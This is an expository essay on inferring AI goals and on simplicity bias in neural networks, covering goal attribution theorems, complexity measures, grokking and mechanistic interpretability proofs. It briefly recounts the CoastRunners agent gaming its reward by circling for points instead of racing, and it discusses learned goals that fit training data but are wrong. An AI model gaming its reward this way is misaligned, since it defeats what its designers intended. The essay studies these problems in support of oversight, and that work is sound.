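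### Means and side effects

A correct description of an agent's goal can leave out what people most need to know, which is how the agent will pursue it. A passenger can expect to reach the airport without knowing whether her driver will run red lights. This hardly matters in chess, because a program that sacrifices its queen harms nobody outside the game. But when an agent manages a company or a power grid, both its methods and its results affect people.

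Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing agent in the video game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a way to get a high score by crashing round in circles. The engineers had chosen the reward function, so they knew exactly what they were rewarding, but the behaviour still surprised them. To predict it, they would have needed to know where the game awarded points and to search as thoroughly as training did for routes that exploited this.

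In terms of the policy bound, the actions depend on the goal, the world model and the planner together. Someone who knows only the goal lacks the other two, and someone who knows all three may still need to run the planner to predict the actions. If the planning is irreducible, the actions are too, however short the goal is.

Some of the means an agent will use can be predicted without running anything. A chess program will usually try to keep its king safe, and an agent that needs money for its goal will probably try to get some. These predictions are vague because they hold across many goals and situations. Researchers have also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Side effects are harder to predict than means because the agent may not represent them. Searching its internals for harmful intentions would miss damage that it neither wants nor foresees.

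### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that researchers can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without further assumptions, even if they know everything it would do in every possible situation. Looking for the simplest goal that explains the behaviour doesn't solve the problem. They were studying machines that learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

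They describe a goal by a reward function R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Since a planner can be any such function, even a very irrational one, every reward function is compatible with every policy given some planner.

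This alone is not surprising. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. But some absurd pairs are extremely simple. Take π to be perfect chess:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead for the moves that best serve the goal | Win |
| Ignores the goal and plays π | None: every move is worth 0 |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move π would make, 0 for any other |
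| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move π would make, 0 for any other |
| Looks ahead for the moves that worst serve the goal | Lose |

All five pairs produce exactly the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle degenerate, since they put all the information about the policy into either the planner or the reward. Given a program for π, one can construct any of the three with a few extra lines of code. If those lines take c₁ bits, then

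K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁.

The policy bound gives the other half of the argument. Any compatible pair (p, R) produces π once a short program applies p to R, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₂. Putting the two together,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

for every compatible pair, including the simplest one. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within a small constant of the minimum. In the chess example, the third pair looks as if it needs an enormous table of rewards, but its reward function can simply run the far-sighted planner to find out which move to reward. The search has moved from the planner into the goal, and the total length has barely changed.

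The last row of the table is more worrying in practice. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, and makes the description barely longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues a goal from one that wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for humans, any reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is longer than the degenerate pairs, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer rather than leave a tie. A reasonable account has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so any particular account includes choices that the policy doesn't determine. These arguments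 are plausible but don't prove the conjecture. They are weaker for an artificial agent with a clean goal and an efficient planner, whose true description may be about as short as the degenerate ones.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is a single symbol. But in any ordinary language the extra lines are short. Penalizing running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its goal and plays π takes hardly any longer than π itself. Requiring the planner and the goal to be equally complex doesn't help either, because someone could use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest, then adjust the split until the lengths match.

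All the pairs predict the same actions, so it doesn't matter which is right if people only want to predict what the agent will do. It matters when someone changes the planner or tries to help the agent get what it wants. Suppose engineers replace the planner with a better one and keep the goal. An agent described by the first row of the table will keep trying to win, but one described by the last row will start trying to lose. A helper that chose the wrong row would work against the agent.

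People nevertheless routinely attribute goals to one another, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. On this view, we infer a goal from behaviour and these assumptions together. Dennett accepted a milder version of it in 1991, when he allowed that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, each finding a real pattern, with no further fact to decide between them.

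For a neural network, there may be a fact about its goal beyond what its behaviour shows, because researchers can examine the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who has a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The action is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a program, one version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call when they were above a half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they were below a half.

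Reading the program settles the question only if the variable that seems to represent her chance of winning really does so. In a trained network nobody has labelled the variables, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one tracks. The theorem therefore rules out inferring goals from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, but it doesn't make them unknowable. Anyone who wants to rely on a network's short goal will need either normative assumptions or some understanding of its mechanism.

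### Systems with no compact goal

The discussion so far applies to an agent that pursues a goal. A network might instead consist of many separate habits with no common goal, and the policy bound would then be of little use. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system is from that case.

Their measure asks how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. It compares the system with an imaginary agent that pursues the goal imperfectly and chooses each action with probability proportional to

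e^(β × value of the action).

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β increases it picks the best action more reliably. For each action the system takes, the probability under this model is divided by the probability if all options were equally likely. The score is the average logarithm of this ratio, using the β that makes the predictions most accurate. If the goal is unknown, the score is the highest one found across a set of candidate goals.

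Suppose a system repeatedly chooses among four options, and only one of them serves the goal. If it always picks that option, the goal predicts every choice, and the score is 2 bits per decision, the maximum with four options. If it picks that option 70% of the time, the score is about 0.64 bits. At 25%, the score is 0, because the goal predicts no better than guessing. In small grid-world experiments, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell when they mixed more random moves into a policy or made the goal easier to reach.

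The score depends heavily on the choice of candidate goals. If the candidates include "1 for whatever this system does, 0 for anything else", every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's third pair. To be informative, the measure has to restrict the candidates, for instance to goals about the state of some part of the world and not about the actions themselves. The assumption that the system pursues its goal imperfectly but without bias is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

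A low score can therefore have several causes. The system may have no goal, or its goal may not be among the candidates. It may pursue a goal with a systematic bias that the model treats as noise. The score also depends on the test situations, so an agent that pursues its goal only when it has access to money could score close to 0 in tests without that access.

A low score also does not mean that a system is hard to explain. A program might choose its actions by rolling dice, while a network might have memorised an arbitrary action for each of a billion situations. Both would score close to 0 for any short list of goals about the outside world, but only the network would need a long explanation.

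## The view that training favours simple functions

An engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that it took a different arbitrary action in each of a billion situations, and its behaviour would have no short description. There is evidence that training rarely produces such an arbitrary function when a simpler one also fits the training examples. If this simplicity bias is strong in large networks, what they compute may have a description much shorter than their weight files. The theoretical argument for the bias starts from random programs.

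### Why random programs print simple things

Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results as 0s and 1s. The chance of getting a million 0s is 2^−1,000,000, the same as for any other string of that length. Now suppose they run the results as a program on a universal computer. If a 200-bit program prints a million 0s, the chance that the first 200 tosses match it is 2^−200. This is tiny, but it is larger than 2^−1,000,000 by a factor with about 300,000 digits. Running the tosses as a program barely raises the chance of getting a typical string, because no program much shorter than the string prints it.

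The coding theorem makes this precise. It uses programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, and K(x) here is the length of the shortest such program for x. Random tosses spell out a given program of length l with probability 2^−l, so the probability that the computer prints x is

P(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p that print x.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x). In 1974, Leonid Levin proved that all the others together can raise the total only by a constant factor:

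2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c does not depend on x. The upper half is the surprising one, since x might have had no short program but an enormous number of long ones. In that case x would be a common output, and common outputs can have short codes, just as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. A program could generate the list of codes and look up x from its code, so x would have a short program after all.

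### A bound that covers neural networks

The coding theorem does not apply to networks directly, because a network is not a universal computer and nobody can compute K(x). Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for any map f from a finite set of inputs to outputs. For a neural network, the architecture determines the map, the input is a setting of all the weights, and the output x is the function the network computes with those weights. P(x) is the share of all weight settings that give x.

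Someone who has f and the size n of the input set could, given unlimited time, run f on every input and list the outputs with their shares. She could then give each output a code of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so that common outputs get short codes. The code is a description of x, so

K(x | f, n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + c,

where K(x | f, n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has access to f and n. Rearranging gives

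P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + c).

A function that takes 1,000 bits to describe therefore can't occupy much more than 2^−1,000 of the weight settings.

To make the bound usable, Dingle and colleagues assumed that f is simple, so that knowing it hardly shortens the description of x, and replaced the complexity with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression method:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The constant a corrects the scale of the estimate and is roughly log₂(N) divided by the largest value of K̃, where N is the number of possible outputs. The constant b shifts the whole bound up or down. Without further information, b is set to 0, an approximation supported by experiment. The bound also requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a non-linear map that doesn't mostly produce pseudorandom outputs, whose short descriptions a compression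 method can't find.

The requirement that f be simple is easy to misapply. The bound is about the map from weights to functions, which is simple because a short program can put any list of weights into an architecture and run it. Dingle and colleagues tested a different map, a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s that turned one string of 32 bits into another. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest, because the table's random entries determined which ones were common. When the table was built from a simple repeated row, the common outputs were simple. A trained network, taken as a map from questions to answers, resembles the random table, since it contains billions of specific numbers.

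The bound also allows simple functions to be rare, although it prevents complex ones from being common. Even a map that produced every output equally often would satisfy it. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, a 2022 paper, found simple but improbable outputs in essentially all the maps it studied. Researchers therefore have to measure whether random weights usually give simple functions.

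### From one neuron to seven inputs

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or +1, is small enough to check by hand. It outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, where b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from the same bell curve. If b is larger in size than w₁ and w₂ together, the inputs can't change the sign of the sum, so the output is constant. If w₁ is larger in size than the other two together, the neuron copies or inverts the first input, and likewise for w₂ and the second input. Each of these three cases has a probability of about 21.6%. Otherwise, one of the four input combinations gives a different output from the other three, as in AND and OR.

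| Kind of function | How many | Chance of each with random weights | Chance of each in a uniform draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 10.8% | 6.25% |
| Copies or inverts one input | 4 | 10.8% | 6.25% |
| One combination differs from the other three | 8 | 4.4% | 6.25% |
| Tests whether the inputs are equal, or different | 2 | 0 | 6.25% |

The simplest functions come up most often because many weight settings produce them. The function in the last row, which tests whether two inputs are equal, is easy to describe but comes up rarely because a single neuron cannot compute it.

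The differences become enormous in a slightly larger network. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each and one binary output. Each of these neurons was a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for the output on each combination, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

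In a uniform draw, any given function has a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. Ten billion such draws would almost certainly never contain the same function twice, since the chance of even one repeat is less than one in a billion billion. With random weights, some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed a curve with no adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r),

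where r is the function's rank, starting with the most common. The curve gives the top function a frequency of about 1.1%, or more than 10^36 times its probability in a uniform draw. The thousandth function still appears about once in 90,000 settings. All the common functions had low estimated complexity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. With ten billion samples, they couldn't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, so they assumed that the curve continues to the last of the 2^128 functions.

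### What counts as simple

The complexity estimate in these experiments comes from the Lempel-Ziv method, an ancestor of common file-compression programs. The method scans a string from left to right and cuts it into chunks, ending each chunk when it no longer matches anything earlier in the string, so repetitive strings produce few chunks. For a string of 128 bits, the estimate is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of chunks, averaged over forward and backward scans. A constant string gets the value 7.

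This method misses many regularities. It would rate the binary digits of pi as highly complex, and its result can depend on the order of the 128 inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore also tried the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and two measures of how often small changes to the input alter the output. The common functions were simple by these measures too.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper on the ideal predictor that weights hypotheses by their Kolmogorov complexity, raises a more basic objection. Every predictor favours simple hypotheses under some measure of description length, because one can define the measure to fit the predictor. The paper concludes that treating the network's preferences as a stand-in for the ideal predictor's is not very useful, or even meaningful. Calling a network "biased towards simplicity" is indeed empty until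 someone specifies the measure. But compressibility, formula size and sensitivity to small changes were all in use as measures of simplicity before these experiments, so their agreement gives the claim some content.

Even together, however, these measures are not equivalent to Kolmogorov complexity. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, has a short description, but changing any one input changes the output. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), transformers struggle to learn functions this sensitive. Networks are also unlikely to learn functions that have a short description but need a long computation. Wolfram's networks, for example, failed to learn the centre column of Rule 30. So the bias seems to favour functions that are short to describe, quick to compute and insensitive to most small changes in their inputs. This is some evidence against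 the view that training finds irreducible computations, at least for the learned function.

### Do trained weights follow the same odds?

Networks are trained before they are used, so the experiments with random weights matter only if training favours similar functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested that training picks a weight setting more or less at random from those that fit the examples, so it is more likely to find a function that more settings produce. In the seven-input network, they compared how often two training methods found particular functions with how often approximately random sampling would find them. The frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter, but agreed much less well when they assumed a narrower spread of random weights. They used variants of gradient descent because the plain version could not fit all the examples in this task.

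Wolfram's mutation search, by contrast, usually missed the simple solution to the 50-step problem, so the result can't be assumed to hold for every architecture and search method.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the bias to limit the errors a network makes on new examples. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights give the right label for every one of m training examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

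−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

They trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The formula gave an upper bound of 13.4% on the error, and the actual error was 2.3%. That bound corresponds to a P(S) of about 2^−2,000, whereas coin tosses would match the labels with a probability of 2^−10,000. To someone who has the images and the architecture, the labels therefore carry about 2,000 bits of information instead of 10,000. The true number of bits may be somewhat higher, because the method for estimating P(S) appears to overestimate probabilities.

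### Separating the bias from the data

A network might generalise well because its architecture favours simple functions or because the training data rule out everything else. To separate the two, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, applied Bayes' rule to functions:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

P(f | S) is the probability that a network ends up computing f after fitting the training set S. The prior P(f) is the share of random weight settings that compute f, which depends on the architecture but not on the data. P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise, whatever the architecture. Its average over training sets of m examples is (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the fraction of all inputs that f gets wrong.

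Enough data can overcome the prior. Suppose the right function is 40 bits more complex than a rival that is wrong on a quarter of inputs, and that there are far more possible inputs than training examples. The prior favours the rival by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. With 64 examples, the rival has about one chance in a hundred million of fitting them all, so it is still about 10,000 times more likely than the right function. Each example reduces the rival's advantage by about 0.4 bits, so the right function is more likely after 97 examples.

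Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias. They kept the seven binary inputs but used ten layers of neurons with a different response curve, the S-shaped function tanh. In such a network, the bias depends on σ, the spread of the random starting weights. At σ = 1 the network resembles a ReLU network, and the bias weakens as σ rises to 8.

Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This is still not enough to make simple functions more likely as a group, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found approximately this at σ = 1. If the probability fell only as 2^−0.7K, functions 100 bits more complex would be about a billion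 (2^30) times more likely as a group.

They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training set, and one picked at random would be wrong on about half of the remaining inputs. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually found more complex ones. In another comparison, the researchers used 100 training examples and took 10,000 samples. All the solutions they found had an estimated complexity of about 70 or more at σ = 8, and about 70 or less at σ = 1.

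Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets, as expected, because a bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple. But a network can still fit complex data. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which networks took not much longer to memorise randomly labelled photographs than to learn the correct labels. Mingard and colleagues found that as the training set grows, the functions a network is likely to learn concentrate around the target's complexity, whether that is high or low.

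Simplicity bias predicts that the function a network learns will not be much more complicated than the data require. It therefore doesn't limit how long a faithful explanation must be, since the network may still memorise any number of arbitrary facts. The prediction matters more for a goal than for a store of facts, because the data may require only a very simple goal.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on the same digit images and a standard set of small colour photographs rose with σ and with the number of layers, as the Bayesian account predicts. These networks were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods, so they relied on the similarity to the seven-input results.

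### Which networks have the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argued that networks have no inherent bias towards simple functions. They gave random weights to many architectures with two inputs and drew each function as a greyscale picture. They measured how quickly the brightness varied and how well the picture compressed. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple pictures, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh or sine neurons produced increasingly complex pictures as the depth or the weights grew.

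Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, made every architecture favour simpler functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying signals together, as a transformer's attention layers do, increased complexity. The number of neurons per layer made no difference. Transformers contain some components that increase complexity and others that reduce it, and when Teney and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights, the text was simple and repetitive.

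This result conflicts less with "an inbuilt Occam's razor" than it seems to. Mingard and colleagues could vary the bias only because it depends on the neurons and the spread of the weights. Teney and colleagues think engineers settled on ReLUs and residual connections partly because these give a bias that suits real data. They also designed an architecture with no preference for simple functions, but it was useless in practice. So the bias is common in successful networks because of choices people made, and a future architecture could have less of it.

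The choice also affects what a network can learn. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by M, and report whether it was at most M/2. With M = 10, a ReLU network learned the rule. With M = 7 or M = 4, the answer changes more often as the sum grows, and the ReLU network fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other types of neuron learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned the networks' bias towards higher complexity. The rule takes one line to state for any M, so this is another case where what is simple for a network differs from what is short to describe.

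### Flat regions and the bits they save

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a similar picture based on how precisely a network's weights have to be specified. Each weight has to be written to many digits if the error rises steeply in every direction from the trained weights, but precision doesn't matter along directions where the error stays flat.

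Take two weights, each between −1 and 1, and allow an excess error of up to 1/10,000. Pointing to a region that fills a share V of all the settings takes log₂(1/V) bits:

| Excess error | Share of settings within the limit | Bits needed | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 13.6 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1% | 6.6 | 1/2 |
| w₁² × w₂² | 5.6% | 4.2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both weights have to be close to 0. In the second, w₂ has no effect. In the third, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is always 0. This network works if either weight is close to 0, which allows even more settings of the weights.

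For small errors ε, the share of settings follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(k−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number k matter less, so the number of bits is roughly λ log₂(1/ε), and halving the permitted error adds about λ bits. A network with d weights and no flat directions has λ = d/2, and flatness reduces λ.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to description length. Suppose someone sends m data points to a person who has the same network architecture, by first describing a trained network and then encoding the data using its predictions. The paper proved that, if the network can represent the true source of the data and the data points are independent, the message need only be about λ log₂(m) bits longer than the best possible code. This is because m data points only justify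 specifying the network to an accuracy of about 1/m. The extra length can be much smaller only if there are flat directions. Without them, a network with a billion weights and a trillion data points has an extra length of about twenty billion bits, which is more than the sixteen billion bits needed to store the weights at sixteen bits each.

Random weights are likely to land in a region that takes few bits to specify, so this account is closely related to the coding argument. A popular idea is that solutions which generalise well occupy large regions, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a consequence of simplicity bias.

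Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The models they used had up to 6.9 billion weights. To estimate λ near the trained weights, they changed the weights slightly at random and measured the average rise in error. They also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the error had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relation was almost exactly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

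The straight line shows that the two measures track the same property of the weights, but not that the models are simple. The coefficient rose during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. The fixed amount was also generous, since it corresponds to giving the correct next token about 40% less probability on average, assuming the usual units of error. Other thresholds gave similar results, however. The estimates of λ depend on technical settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. Even a very low coefficient would mean only that the list of weights could be shortened for someone who already has the architecture, not that it would be easier to understand.

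### Evidence from transformers

Nobody can repeat the seven-input experiment on a language model, because no one could list its outputs for every possible input. Researchers have instead studied narrower properties of transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which transformers had a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and in which models similar to BERT learned simple functions first. It also describes experiments with test inputs longer than any in training, where transformers tended to learn the shortest RASP program that fits the data. RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. A RASP program is closer to what interpretability researchers want than a compression score, because people can read it.

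A strong bias towards simple functions can also prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work from the same year showing that, because transformers have an extreme simplicity bias, it is possible to construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn the right rule. When some labels are wrong, no simple rule fits every example, and a network with a strong simplicity bias may learn a rule that misses a real but complicated pattern.

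*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* claims that large language models often converge to the simplest functions that explain their training data, but its evidence for particular models is more limited. In GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, the output tends to depend on a small part of the input, a pattern that the usual measure of sensitivity does not fully explain. These models are small by current standards. A function can also depend on a small part of its input without having a short description. For example, a network that looks up telephone numbers may need only the name in the question and still have to store the whole directory.

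### What a simple learned goal would look like

A bias towards simple functions doesn't necessarily select the function the designers wanted. Teney and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits next to a band of colour. In training, the correct answer was proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could score well using either. They tested the networks on images where only one of the two matched the answer. The networks with the strongest simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias were best at reading the digits, and those that favoured more complex functions were worse.

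More training images of the same kind would not solve this. Under Bayes' rule, two functions that fit all the examples have the same likelihood, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, however many examples there are. The designers need examples in which the digit and the colour indicate different labels. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long defeated engineers, because these probably rely on superficial features that won't predict the answer elsewhere.

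The same could happen with goals. If the satisfied customers in every training example are exactly the ones who have stopped complaining, the bias favours whichever policy is simpler for the network, and the learned goal could be short but wrong. A short wrong goal may be easier for interpretability researchers to find than a long one. But they can't assume that the simplest description they find is the intended goal, or that the network learned the intended goal because that goal fits the training data.

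The bias also acts on the whole policy, not on its division into a goal and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs all produce the same policy, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour one pair over another. If the bias makes a compact policy likely, it helps to predict what the agent will do in new situations, but it doesn't reveal the agent's goal.

The claim that the bias favours goal-directed policies is an extrapolation, because none of the functions in the seven-input experiments has a goal. A policy built from a short goal and a short planner has a shorter description than a long table of unrelated habits, so the coding argument allows it to be much more probable. But the bound doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common, and planning can take a long computation, which the networks in these experiments seem to avoid. A few rough habits that score almost as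 well might be simpler for a network than a goal and a planner.

Engineers usually turn a language model into an agent by training it further, starting from weights that already contain what it learned from text. The relevant prior for a function is then closer to how easily the existing model can change into one that computes it than to the share of random weight settings that compute it. A goal that appears often in human writing might be easy to reach even if it would be very improbable with random weights. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases of the training method beyond the simplicity bias they measured. How strongly those biases favour short goals is unknown.

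## Does a simple function come with a simple mechanism?

If training favours simple functions, a network's outputs may follow a short rule. The internal steps that produce them could still be long and complicated, because many different mechanisms can compute the same function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict a network's behaviour from its weights, gives a small example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and 15 AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, because half of it computes the opposite of the other half and an OR gate combines the two results.

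The theory behind simplicity bias rules out only some of the complicated mechanisms that could produce a simple function. Two elaborate calculations that cancel exactly should be rare, because they need precisely matched weights. But a network can also compute results that a later layer ignores, or split one job across dozens of neurons, and neither requires much precision.

In the worst case, someone could deliberately hide the mechanism behind a simple function. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs for the same function was the original. Studying weights obfuscated this way could be hopeless, however simple the function. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to obfuscate anything, so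 we have to examine trained networks to see how readable they are.

### Adding on a clock

The best case for readable mechanisms comes from modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles.

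Seven numbers are enough to show the method. Each step around a clock with seven hours is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |

Two school formulas then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

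cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. This is correct, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined position. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much when the clock has many hours. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network therefore uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On a second seven-hour clock, where each number sits at twice its usual angle, different wrong answers come close:

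| Candidate | First clock | Second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies in their network. Removing these from its outputs destroyed its accuracy, while removing all the others did not reduce it. A programmer would not add numbers this way, but a reader who knows some trigonometry can follow the method.

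### Complexity rises, then falls

Networks often learn this method late. They first get every training example right while failing on new ones, then suddenly succeed on new ones too after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how complex small transformers were at each stage of learning to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113. Compressing the weight file directly showed almost no change in complexity over training, because most of the file is noise from the random starting weights and the training procedure. So they first simplified each network by rounding its weights and replacing its weight matrices with approximations that have fewer independent directions. They searched for the most compressible version whose error on the training data stayed within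 a set distance of the original's, then compressed it with a standard program. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made without simplifying the networks first.

Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training examples and fell as they began to generalise, as one would expect if a general rule replaced a stored list. The addition network trains on about 2,550 sums, and storing their answers without using any pattern takes about 17,000 bits. The clock method takes far fewer bits and covers all 12,769 possible sums.

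Complexity fell only in networks trained with some penalty on it, such as the usual one on large weights. Networks trained without a penalty stayed complex and never generalised, so simplicity bias alone was not enough to make networks simple in these experiments.

A smaller compressed file doesn't make the mechanism readable either. The main experiments allowed the error to change by up to 1, which in the usual units could cut the probability of the right answer by almost two thirds, though stricter and looser limits gave the same pattern. DeMoss and colleagues also put the compressed sizes into a formula that gives an upper limit on how often a network fails on new examples. With 2,550 examples, a network has to shrink to roughly 5,000 bits before the formula can guarantee anything about its error rate, and the formula gave no informative guarantee for any of the networks. A standard compression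 program evidently can't find a description as short as "add the angles".

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) also found that networks compress before they generalise, using a different measure based on the number of distinct linear calculations in a network. One of the networks, trained on the logical operation XOR, switched between two solutions that both generalised. So a network's mechanism may still change after it has learned the right function.

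### How understanding shortens a proof

An account of a mechanism can sound convincing and still omit most of what matters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run a network on all of them. Doing so gives the longest proof and the most accurate bound.

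The mechanism is easy to describe. A transformer's attention step takes a weighted average over its inputs, and in these networks the weight grows exponentially with the size of the number, multiplying by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. If the inputs are 7, 50, 52 and 10, then 52 gets about 92% of the weight, 50 gets about 8%, and the others get almost nothing. The network then copies whatever it has attended to, so it outputs 52.

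Knowing how the network is put together saves an enormous amount of checking. Gross and colleagues showed that they only had to test inputs containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network gets all the relevant inputs of this kind right, it also gets the mixed ones right. Using more of the mechanism made the proofs shorter still:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
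|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
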